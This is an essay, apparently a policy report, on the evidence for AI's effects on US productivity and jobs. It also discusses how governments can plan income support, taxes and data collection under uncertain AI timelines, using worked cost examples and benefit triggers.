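This calculation can't show what caused the rise. If output keeps growing at its old pace while growth in hours slows, measured productivity rises whatever the reason. A bank that uses AI to process the same loans with fewer clerks would produce this pattern. CSIS accepts that, but offers other evidence against AI as the cause. Growth in capital also slowed, which would be odd if firms were investing heavily in technology to replace workers. The industries that cut hours most after 2022 were also the ones that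 had kept the most surplus staff through 2021.

Suppose a hotel kept 100 employees in 2021 when it had enough guests for 90. If ten of them later leave and the hotel doesn't replace them, output per worker rises 11% with no new technology. The hotel can do this only once. (It also has no need to rehire the ten, so growth should slow afterwards, but the gain itself can last.)

Surplus staff can explain which industries cut hours, but they do not easily explain the rise in national productivity. Keeping unneeded workers lowers productivity and letting them go raises it again, so the two effects should roughly cancel out over the whole period. Instead, growth in output per hour has averaged 2.3% a year for nearly seven years, compared with 1.5% before, leaving output per hour about 5% above the old trend. Either firms already had surplus staff in 2019, or they have gone from too many workers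 to too few, or something else has raised productivity.

There is some evidence that firms are working their staff and equipment harder. The San Francisco Fed publishes a measure of total factor productivity that removes this effect, and CSIS reports that it grew only 0.07% in the year to early 2026, while labour productivity grew about 2.5%. *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence’s Impact on Productivity Growth* (Sytsma, 2025), published by RAND, estimates that better equipment and a more skilled workforce have together contributed about 1.3 percentage points a year since 2023. If that also held in the year to early 2026, roughly 1.1 points came from harder use of people and machines, which firms can't keep increasing for long. This evidence is weak, though, because it covers only one year of the Fed's measure.

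Sytsma finds that the contribution of capital per hour worked to productivity growth changed the most, rising from 0.3 points a year in the 2010s to 0.9. Capital per hour rises when investment booms, but also when hours stop growing. If capital's share is one third, the slowdown in hours that CSIS reports would by itself account for about 0.4 points of the 0.6-point increase. The contribution of workers' skills and experience doubled from 0.2 to 0.4 points, possibly in part because firms were hiring fewer beginners.

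Slow growth in hours also may not mean that firms want fewer workers. Barr (2026), in *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?*, said in February that job creation and labour force growth had both been near zero over the past year. CSIS argues that a real technology boom should look like the internet boom of 1995 to 2000, when output growth rose to about 5% a year, well above its usual 3%. Barr's point weakens that comparison, because an economy with hardly any new workers could have a real boom and still grow much more slowly.

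### Do the industries that use AI improve faster?

If AI were behind the recent productivity gains, the industries that use it most should have improved most. That happened with computers in the 1990s. Stiroh (2002), cited in a Federal Reserve speech, found the largest gains in the industries that used information technology most intensively. CSIS tried six measures of exposure to AI, including one based on about two million conversations with Claude. None predicted which industries cut hours after 2022 or which had faster productivity growth.

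CSIS's test may have come too early. Its detailed industry figures end in 2024, and Korinek and colleagues estimate that even in mid-2026 people used AI for only about 1.4% of the economy's work. An industry that used AI for 3% of its work in 2024 and saved a third of the time on that work would have raised its productivity by about 1% over roughly two years. A gain that small is easy to miss among the ordinary differences between industries. CSIS claims only to rule out effects large enough to move whole industries by 2024.

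Syverson compared broad sectors using data up to 2025. Sectors where more companies used AI contributed more to the rise in productivity growth, but the relationship was weak enough to be due to chance. Retail weakens the correlation because its productivity improved a lot with little AI use. Without retail the correlation more than doubles, though Syverson warns against excluding a sector because it doesn't fit. His comparison period starts in 2019, so it includes several years before generative AI.

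*Goldman finds 'no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs found no meaningful link across the economy, but gains of about 30% in two particular uses. Other studies of individual workplaces also show benefits. In research that Sytsma reviews, customer-service staff with an AI assistant resolved 14% more problems per hour, and beginners 34% more. But experienced programmers in another study worked more slowly with AI while believing it had sped them up, which is a good reason to be careful with surveys of managers. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) found that American executives reported larger gains than those measured, and that most firms' use of AI was still shallow.

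The most promising industry figures come from the information sector, which includes publishing, broadcasting, telecommunications and data centres. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that output per worker there rose 13.7% in the year to mid-2026, compared with 2.2% in the whole economy. The sector's productivity has long grown faster than the economy's, but its average growth since 2010 was 7.7%. The sector employs only 1.8% of workers, so even an AI boom there could leave the rest of the country almost unchanged. Data centres also produce a lot with very few staff, so building more of them would raise the sector's output per worker even if no publisher or broadcaster used AI any better.

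### Building data centres

Building data centres affects the economy long before anyone knows whether the AI inside them is useful. In *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, Furman (2026) estimated this effect using the Fed's model of the American economy. Companies now spend about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP, on data centres and the equipment in them. By the third quarter of 2026, this spending was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend, but it had raised GDP by only about 0.3%.

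Imports account for most of the difference. When an American company buys $100 of foreign chips, investment and imports both rise by $100. Statisticians subtract imports when they calculate GDP, so GDP stays the same. Furman assumes that 75% of the extra spending goes abroad. The boom also pushes up interest rates, which discourages other investment. Over the past year, after adjusting for costs, spending fell 22% on new factories and 13% on offices and warehouses, though higher interest rates may not be the only reason.

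The rise in share prices during the boom has boosted the economy about as much as the construction has, because richer shareholders spend more. Together the two have raised GDP by about 0.6% and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points. If both reversed, growth would be about half a percentage point lower the following year and a quarter of a point lower the year after. Furman stresses that these estimates come from one model, and that the true import share could be higher.

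None of this includes gains from using AI. Furman believes a small increase in productivity has begun, but calls the signs "debatable and not large". A finance ministry that took growth from construction as proof that AI makes workers more productive would be mistaking spending on the machines for gains from using them. The mistake could get larger if the planned projects go ahead. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) estimates that they would take investment averaging 3.6% of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, a larger share than the railways or electrification took.

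### Output that the statistics miss

Official figures could also be missing gains that already exist. Many people use chatbots for free, and GDP barely counts the benefit. If a lawyer uses AI to write a better contract at the same price, statisticians will probably record no change. Intangible investment may be the biggest problem. Sytsma compares a company that spends $100 million on a factory with one that spends the same amount on an AI model, new procedures and retraining. The factory counts as investment, while much of the other company's spending counts as an ordinary running cost.

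This can produce a productivity J-curve, in which measured productivity first dips and later rises faster than actual productivity. Suppose a firm has 100 workers who produce 100 units a year, and it assigns five of them to reorganise the business around AI. Measured output falls to 95, although the five are producing something valuable. A year later they return to their old jobs, and the reorganised firm produces 110. Statisticians record a jump of 16%, but the real improvement is 10%. Syverson and two co-authors found that for earlier technologies, productivity could be underestimated for well over a decade.

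The J-curve is a sound idea, but it can explain almost any result, since productivity may be weak while firms are still investing and strong once the investment starts to pay off. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports that Erik Brynjolfsson, who developed the theory with Syverson and Daniel Rock, thinks the "harvest phase" has already begun. To test the theory, economists would need to measure the hidden investment directly, for example by counting the hours staff spend on reorganisation.

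### Young workers in exposed jobs

The clearest sign of a possible AI effect on employment is among people starting their careers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used monthly records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, to compare workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, such as software engineering and customer service, with others in less exposed work. Employment in the exposed group fell relative to the less exposed group, by 13% according to the first version of the study and 16% according to the November 2025 version. Older workers in the same occupations saw no such fall.

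The 13% relative fall compares employment in exposed occupations with employment in unexposed ones, so it doesn't mean that 13% of these young people lost their jobs. If employment rose 10% in the unexposed occupations and fell 4% in the exposed ones, the relative fall would be about 13%. *年轻人的困境，不只是“更难找工作”* (冷眸, 2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu, reports that a simpler version of the gap had reached 19% by June 2026, up from 15% a year earlier, mostly because firms were hiring fewer people. Brynjolfsson and colleagues caution that the gap shrinks once they account for education, that part of it began before generative AI was widespread, and that it is larger in ADP's records than in some national surveys.

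A Danish study casts more doubt on AI as the cause. Karger and colleagues report that Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) found a similar decline among young workers in Denmark, but no link between the decline and whether their employers had adopted AI. If AI were replacing junior workers, one would expect the firms that use it to cut back more. This suggests a cause that affected adopters and non-adopters alike, such as weaker demand. AI could still be a factor, because a firm might stop hiring juniors in anticipation of tools it hasn't bought yet. Davis (2026), whom Karger and colleagues also cite, found that pay had not fallen in American sectors highly exposed to AI, though average pay can hold up because there are fewer low-paid beginners.

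Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant increase in graduate unemployment in the summer of 2026 compared with earlier summers, with older graduates or with young people without degrees. The result was the same when they included graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking for one. This is compatible with the payroll study. If AI prevents a graduate from finding work as a programmer and they take a job in a shop instead, they still count as employed.

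National unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, slightly lower than in June and far below Amodei's 10–20%. Hiring was weak. *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* (Mutikani, 2026) reports an average of 63,000 new jobs a month in the third quarter and a small loss in November. Furman attributes a 0.3-point reduction in unemployment to the AI boom's effect on data centres and share prices, without which the rate would have been about 4.3%. That difference is roughly 500,000 people, so AI could have put a similar number out of work without raising the overall rate.

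### What a missing effect says about the next decade

If productivity growth varies by about 1 percentage point from year to year for reasons unrelated to AI, the uncertainty in its average after n years is 1/√n percentage points. Economists usually look for an effect at least twice that size. An effect of 0.68 points a year, as in Aghion and Bunel's forecast, would therefore take about nine years to show up clearly, and CBO's 0.1 points a year would take 400 years. Economists will never be able to confirm or refute CBO's allowance from national figures, but they would soon see growth like that in Anthropic's extreme scenario.

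Computers also took a long time to affect the statistics. American companies invested heavily in them through the 1970s and 1980s, and in 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere "but in the productivity statistics". *Lessons from Past Productivity Booms* (Ferguson, 2004) puts labour productivity growth at about 1.5% a year from 1973 to 1995 and about 3% a year after that. A 1987 forecast that computers would do little for growth would have been wrong within a decade.

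But economists remember computers because the gains eventually came. Japan's Fifth Generation machines did nothing for productivity in their first ten years or afterwards. The possibility of a delay makes the lack of a boom so far less informative, but it isn't evidence that one is coming. Suppose an official gives a 50% chance to a large AI effect by 2036. If the effect is coming, there may be an 80% chance that national data would show no clear sign of it yet, and if it isn't, a 95% chance. Seeing no clear sign should then lower the official's estimate only to 46%. The same data are stronger evidence against forecasts with close deadlines. For example, unemployment would have to rise by 6 points in three and a half years to reach even the bottom of Amodei's range.

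### Data that would separate the explanations

The rival explanations for faster productivity growth predict different things over the next few years:

| If the main cause is | Then |
|---|---|
| Firms shedding surplus staff | Growth slows once the surplus is gone, most of all in the industries that had kept the most people |
| Harder use of staff and equipment | Some of the gain disappears when firms hire again |
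| More data centres | Capital per hour keeps rising, but TFP doesn't, and most of the gain stays in the information sector |
| Use of AI | TFP rises first at firms that use AI heavily, and the gain survives a recovery in hiring |

Industry figures for 2025 and 2026 will help, because many more firms used AI in those years. Countries that use American AI but build few data centres would also be useful to study, since any gains from AI there would have to come from using it rather than from construction. The best evidence would follow individual firms. If similar companies adopted AI in different years, and each became more productive soon after adopting it, a recession or a change in interest rates could hardly explain the pattern. The records would have to show how much each firm used AI, because a yes-or-no survey would count a company with three chatbot subscriptions the same as one that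 uses AI for all its billing.

American statistics don't yet allow this. The national accounts have no separate line for AI, so Highfill and Samuels (2026), at the agency that calculates GDP, had to estimate its effects indirectly. In their main model, AI raises productivity and shifts employment towards younger workers, the opposite of what the payroll study suggests. The results were less robust under a different assumption about when AI became widespread. A bipartisan Senate bill, the AI DATA Act, would expand federal data collection on AI. If those data included when each firm began using AI, economists would no longer have to assume the date.

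## How to plan when the timing is unknown

Economists may need most of a decade of national statistics to recognise even a sizeable AI effect. A government that wants a new income-support system working by 2032 can't wait that long. It first has to pass a law, replace old computers and train staff, so it must choose while forecasts still differ.

### Two errors

A government that prepares for AI progress too early may retrain people whose old jobs survive, build power lines for data centres that never open, or borrow against growth that doesn't arrive. Hospitals would have made this mistake if they had followed Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists.

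It can also fail to act on progress that comes early. About three quarters of American federal revenue comes from labour, according to *The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026), so mass layoffs would reduce receipts just as more people needed help. (That figure includes tax on retirement income, which layoffs wouldn't reduce.) *When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base* (Ieong, Saputra and colleagues) argues that governments' AI strategies implicitly assume the opposite, that higher productivity will raise revenue.

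Money alone wouldn't be enough either. In its economic policy framework, Anthropic (2026) notes that pandemic claims overwhelmed many states' unemployment systems, which took months to set up emergency extensions and paid out billions of dollars improperly.

GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* describes the same dilemma, and Sarma and colleagues add that the harm from acting too late is easier to see than the harm from acting too soon. After a disaster, everyone can see who failed to prepare, but nobody can count the inventions that a premature rule prevented. They conclude that officials may give too little weight to the second kind of harm. In labour policy the bias could easily run the other way, because auditors will find an empty retraining centre, while hardly anyone notices a missing benefit reform until there is a crisis.

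### A decision with invented numbers

Suppose a government has three choices. Full preparation costs 10 and prevents all the damage. Waiting costs nothing unless AI arrives fast, in which case the damage is 60. Partial preparation costs 3 and cuts the damage to 25. If p is the probability that AI arrives fast, the expected costs are:

| Choice | Cost if AI arrives fast | Cost otherwise | Expected cost |
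|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 60 | 0 | 60p |
| Prepare partly | 28 | 3 | 3 + 25p |
| Prepare fully | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Waiting and partial preparation cost the same when 60p = 3 + 25p, a probability of 3/35, or about 9%. Partial and full preparation cost the same when 3 + 25p = 10, a probability of 28%. So waiting is cheapest below 9%, partial preparation between 9% and 28%, and full preparation above 28%.

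The government doesn't need a date for this decision. An official who puts the chance at 10% and a colleague who puts it at 25% should both vote for partial preparation. Whether they expect AI in 2029 or 2031 also doesn't matter, provided the preparation would be ready by then. A better forecast would be useful only if it moved one of their estimates below 9% or above 28%.

Planners need the probability of the damage, but most published forecasts give the probability of something else. The economists in the Karger survey put the chance of rapid AI progress at 14%. If rapid progress would cause mass job losses only half the time, the relevant probability is 7%. Waiting is cheaper at 7%, although a 14% chance would seem to favour partial preparation.

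The answer also depends on the size of the loss. In this table, partial preparation always prevents the same proportion of the damage:

| Damage if AI arrives fast and the government has waited | Partial preparation is cheapest above | Full preparation is cheapest above |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 17% | 56% |
| 60 | 9% | 28% |
| 120 | 4% | 14% |

Three officials who all put the chance at 15% could therefore make three different choices. Forecasters have worked far more on the timing of AI than on the size of these losses, though an error in either can lead to the wrong policy.

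Sarma and colleagues worry that an argument from lopsided costs can justify almost any precaution, since someone can always point to a possible catastrophe. But a low probability limits which precautions are worth their cost. At a probability of 1%, partial preparation costs 3 and saves an average of 0.35. To justify it, someone would have to show that it prevents damage of 300, five times the whole loss in the example.

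### RAND's planning advice

In their review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues advise officials to treat forecasts as a source of scenarios instead of planning for the most likely date. The scenarios worth planning for are plausible, would matter a great deal and currently lack a plan. The reviewers warn against planning only for comfortable futures, partly because plans for a hard case often work in an easier one. They also want forecasters to answer conditional questions. A minister who hears that an event has a 20% chance of happening learns little about whether a particular policy would change that chance.

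Policies differ in how much they depend on timing. Some are worth having whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050, such as technical experts inside government, the ability to test AI systems, and forums for international coordination. Others make sense only if it arrives soon, such as imposing strict safety rules now, or only if it arrives late, such as a wait-and-see approach to jobs. Officials should state their assumptions about timing openly and decide how to revisit them.

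What should prompt action differs by field:

| Field | What should prompt action |
|---|---|
| Security and safety | A demonstration that AI has a dangerous ability, before anyone releases the model |
| Research, computing and training of specialists | Nothing, because support should continue steadily |
| Jobs, benefits and education | Observed changes in employment, pay and productivity |

The advice on research is the weakest of the three. As Sarma and colleagues argue, stopping and restarting programmes is expensive. That is a reason to keep funding steady, but it doesn't determine how much to spend. Whether Britain should expand its public computing fivefold or twentyfold depends on a forecast.

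The advice on jobs has an exception. If AI automated office work very quickly, people could lose their jobs faster than they could retrain or new industries could hire them. Sarma and colleagues therefore want governments to prepare their response in advance, including budget room for larger unemployment benefits, and to put it into effect when the effects of automation appear.

They give two examples of events that should make officials revise plans based on long timelines. One is AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own, and the other is AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. The first may be close. METR's 50% time horizon was about a working week in November 2026, and if it doubles every four months, it would reach two weeks around March 2027. But that horizon describes self-contained tasks that AI fails half the time, and a strict official could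 say that AI had completed no real project, so the trigger needs a named test and a required success rate.

Sarma and colleagues expect yearly reviews to be too slow if transformative abilities appear in the late 2020s. They also concede that many of their preparations would not be ready under the shortest timelines. In the example, partial preparation would never be the cheapest choice if it were only half finished and cut the damage from 60 to 50.

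### Triggers that go off too late

A good trigger lets a government start small. Suppose a government has spent 3 on partial preparation and puts the chance of fast AI at 20%. Without a trigger, its expected cost is 8. With enough warning, it could complete the preparation for another 7, so a trigger that always came in time would lower the expected cost to 4.4. If the trigger were too late half the time, the cost would be 6.2. If it also gave a false alarm in one of every ten slow futures, the cost would rise only to about 6.8, so late warnings do more harm than false alarms in this example.

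The United States has had an automatic trigger for unemployment benefits since 1970. Most states pay benefits for 26 weeks, and the Extended Benefits programme adds 13 or 20 weeks when a state's unemployment passes certain thresholds. The programme rarely switches on because the thresholds are very strict and states can easily opt out of the looser ones, according to *Should We Have Automatic Triggers for Unemployment Benefit Duration* (Chodorow-Reich, Ganong and Gruber, 2022).

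A more sensitive trigger extends unemployment benefits sooner, but it also targets them somewhat less precisely. Chodorow-Reich and colleagues simulated workers' weekly job histories in each state and found that triggers designed to go off at the start of a recession extended benefits in healthier labour markets than past extensions had. The extensions that Congress improvised in the recessions of 2001 and 2007–09 covered about as many extra weeks in total, but more of those weeks went to places where jobs were scarcest.

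For AI, choosing the wrong measure could do more harm than choosing the wrong threshold. Anthropic proposes three levels of response, tied mainly to the unemployment rate. At about 5%, the government would offer programs such as wage insurance and investment accounts. At about 10%, it would lengthen unemployment benefits, pay people who had exhausted them, and regulate how fast firms replace workers. If unemployment passed its historical peaks, the government would look for new taxes and ways to redistribute income.

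Under rapid AI progress, economists expect unemployment of only 6%, along with millions of people leaving the labour force, so the stronger measures might never start. Anthropic does recommend watching participation, pay and labour's share of income as well, but it sets no thresholds for them. (It also has an interest in which rules apply to AI companies, though a plan to regulate the pace of layoffs is hardly an advertisement for its product.)

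### Gaming and political will

Companies can influence some measures much more easily than others. Sarma and colleagues report that Meta submitted a specially tuned model to a public leaderboard that differed substantially from the model it released. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The contributing mathematicians learned this only when OpenAI announced a model's score. Both companies had reasons to want high scores, but if a high score brought regulation, a company would have a reason to keep its score low.

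Counts of layoffs caused by AI have a similar weakness. GovAI doubts that anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI. The *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026*, a Senate bill from Mark Warner and Ted Budd, relies on voluntary disclosure, and the firms with the most AI layoffs have the least reason to disclose them. The national unemployment rate avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on how companies label their job cuts. The cause of a layoff also hardly matters for income support, since people who lose their jobs to an oil shock need to pay rent too.

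Even an accurate trigger does nothing if politicians ignore it. AI has passed professional examinations and surpassed benchmarks that were meant to last for years, but Sarma and colleagues observe that no single milestone changed policy dramatically. In MIT Economics' *Economists weigh a new approach to unemployment insurance*, Gruber complains that Congress often extends unemployment benefits at the last minute, or a week or two after they have expired. An automatic rule extends benefits unless Congress votes to stop them. The extra cost is close to zero, since Congress usually extends them in the end.

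Sarma and colleagues advise against automatic "trip wires" for AI capabilities because officials can't define the thresholds well beforehand, experts will dispute what the thresholds mean, and the right response depends on circumstances. They want an indicator to start a review without committing officials to a particular response.

It makes sense to use both approaches for different purposes. A mistaken benefit extension costs a few weeks of payments and ends when unemployment falls, so a government can safely make it automatic. A mistaken tax reform or ban on a type of AI is much harder to undo, so a review is better for those decisions. Automatic benefits are also limited because Congress designed them for temporary job loss, as Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* emphasises, and another 20 weeks of payments won't bring back an occupation that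 has disappeared.

### Starting small

The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* favours improving unemployment insurance, which all 50 states already have, because any new universal programme raises contentious questions about eligibility and oversight. The economist Ioana Marinescu's proposal in The Digitalist Papers' *Resilient by Design* would settle some of those questions early. It combines time-limited insurance for workers displaced by AI with a small cash payment to everyone, funded by a tax on the digital sector. The government could raise the payment if jobs became scarce across the economy.

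A payment of $10 a month to every adult would cost about $30 billion a year. It would add little to anyone's income, but the government would learn whether the payments reached people. Even if the payment is easy to raise later, it might be hard to withdraw, so it should start at an amount the government could afford permanently.

Taxes can follow a similar sequence. Korinek and Lockwood would tax AI services when consumers buy them, which fits into existing sales taxes and raises money even if progress stalls. They would avoid taxing robots and computing hardware for now, because that would discourage investment. A tax on the wealth that fully autonomous AI companies accumulate could wait until such companies exist. Korinek now works at Anthropic, which a tax on computing would hurt. But his objection applies to taxes on any productive equipment, and Anthropic lists taxes on computing as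 a possibility for the most severe case.

They also recommend public funds that own shares in AI companies, because the returns would grow with AI's effect on the economy. Such a fund is attractive because it would pay the most if wages did worst. They say the returns would stay modest if AI stalls, but that seems too optimistic for a fund that buys near the top of a boom, which could lose much of its money.

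Some steps can't wait for a trigger. Anthropic argues that investment accounts for citizens must start before disruption is visible, because they grow slowly. At a return of 5% a year, $1,000 becomes about $1,160 in three years and $2,650 in twenty. If mass job losses came in 2030, accounts opened in 2027 would provide almost no income support.

### The AI DATA Act

Every trigger depends on the data behind it. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Authorization and Transparency Act* (2026), or AI DATA Act, would require:

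- a monthly survey of employers on job openings, hiring, resignations and layoffs, broken down by industry, occupation and area
- a household survey of how people divide their time between work, care, education and other activities
- surveys that follow the same people for years, to see what happens to their earnings and careers
- questions to businesses about their use of AI and its effects on staffing, with results every quarter
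- a yearly report that combines these sources.

The breakdown by occupation may be the most useful part, because an industry total doesn't change when a bank cuts 200 clerks and hires 200 engineers.

CSIS calls better measurement a cheap hedge, and the example supports this. A trigger that always gave enough warning lowered the expected cost from 8 to 4.4, which saved more than the partial preparation cost. But the bill leaves the amount of funding to a later Congress. The business questions and the yearly report would also end ten years after the bill became law. If it became law in 2027, they would stop in 2037, possibly before AI's main effects on employment and ten years before the date AI researchers gave for high-level machine intelligence.

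### Forecasts that change the outcome

Forecasts of AI progress can affect that progress. Predictions of powerful AI, for example, can attract the money and researchers needed to build it. Sarma and colleagues compare such forecasts to Moore's law, Gordon Moore's observation about the steady improvement of computer chips, which he called "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". The chip industry adopted it as a timetable, and companies that fell behind expected to lose customers.

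AI investment also carries financial risks. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, credits this investment with supporting global growth but describes its financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for example, a chip maker invests in an AI company that spends the money on its chips. The Bank warns that these links make trouble in one part of the financial system more likely to spread to others.

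Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) gives the Bank's estimates. The largest cloud-computing companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds this year, over twice as much as last year. Including debts and commitments that don't appear on their balance sheets, they owe more than $4 trillion. With chip makers and data-centre operators added, the industry's bond issuance exceeds the borrowing of some large countries' governments, including Britain's. (On 1 October, Dina (2026), in *‘Not everybody always wins’*, had reported a figure of about $450 billion for all AI debt issued so far in 2026.)

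The Bank thinks the commitments could come under strain if investors lowered their expectations of AI revenue. Suppose a company has committed to $20 billion a year in data-centre leases because it expects $30 billion in revenue. If revenue is only $18 billion, 40% below the forecast, the expected surplus of $10 billion becomes a loss of $2 billion. Lenders then become cautious with similar companies, which build fewer data centres, and AI may improve more slowly as a result. An overoptimistic revenue forecast could therefore mean that a capability forecast that would otherwise have been accurate is too optimistic as well.

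The Bank also suspects that AI's demand for capital is pushing up real interest rates around the world. If so, governments are already paying more on their debts because of gains that may be years away. There was no crisis when the report appeared. Shares in the Nasdaq index had lost more than $4 trillion in a week, but prices partly recovered and other markets were little affected.

Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that bubbles happen, but they rate capital spending among the most robust signals of AI's direction because investors risk their own money. If investors are spending because they believe the forecasts, however, an official who counts both the forecasts and the spending as evidence is partly counting the same opinion twice.

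Forecasts can also lead to policies that prevent what they predict. If Amodei's warning of 10–20% unemployment persuaded Congress to slow layoffs, and unemployment peaked at 7%, the forecast would count as a miss even if unemployment would have reached 10% without the policy. Forecasters can reduce this problem by giving separate forecasts with and without the policy.

### When hedging becomes an excuse

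A government that would prefer to do nothing can use advice to stay flexible and keep monitoring as an excuse. It can review a panel of indicators every year and always find that the evidence is mixed. Recent bills in Congress give this concern some support. GovAI counted six on AI and jobs in the year to March 2026, mainly to collect data or support training, and says a fuller response would still need measures such as stronger unemployment insurance.

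But the hedge in the example, partial preparation, costs 3, and the government has to spend it before it knows whether AI will arrive fast. A government that only monitors is choosing to wait, which is the most expensive of the three choices above a probability of 17%. An official who puts the chance of serious damage at 5% still has good reason to wait, but should say openly that this is the choice instead of calling it flexibility.

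A plan is harder to use as an excuse for delay if it states what the government will buy this year, which measurement would lead it to change the plan, and when it will next decide. Legislators can also schedule a larger benefit to begin on a set date unless they vote against it.

Uncertainty about AI is an especially weak reason to delay work that would be useful anyway. A state that replaces its old benefits computers, for example, will pay people faster in the next recession, whatever causes it. *AI Is New. The Challenge of Mass Unemployment Isn’t*, from the American workers' rights group NELP, argues that policymakers can act without knowing how many jobs AI will displace or how quickly, and treats the pandemic as a warning against waiting for a crisis.
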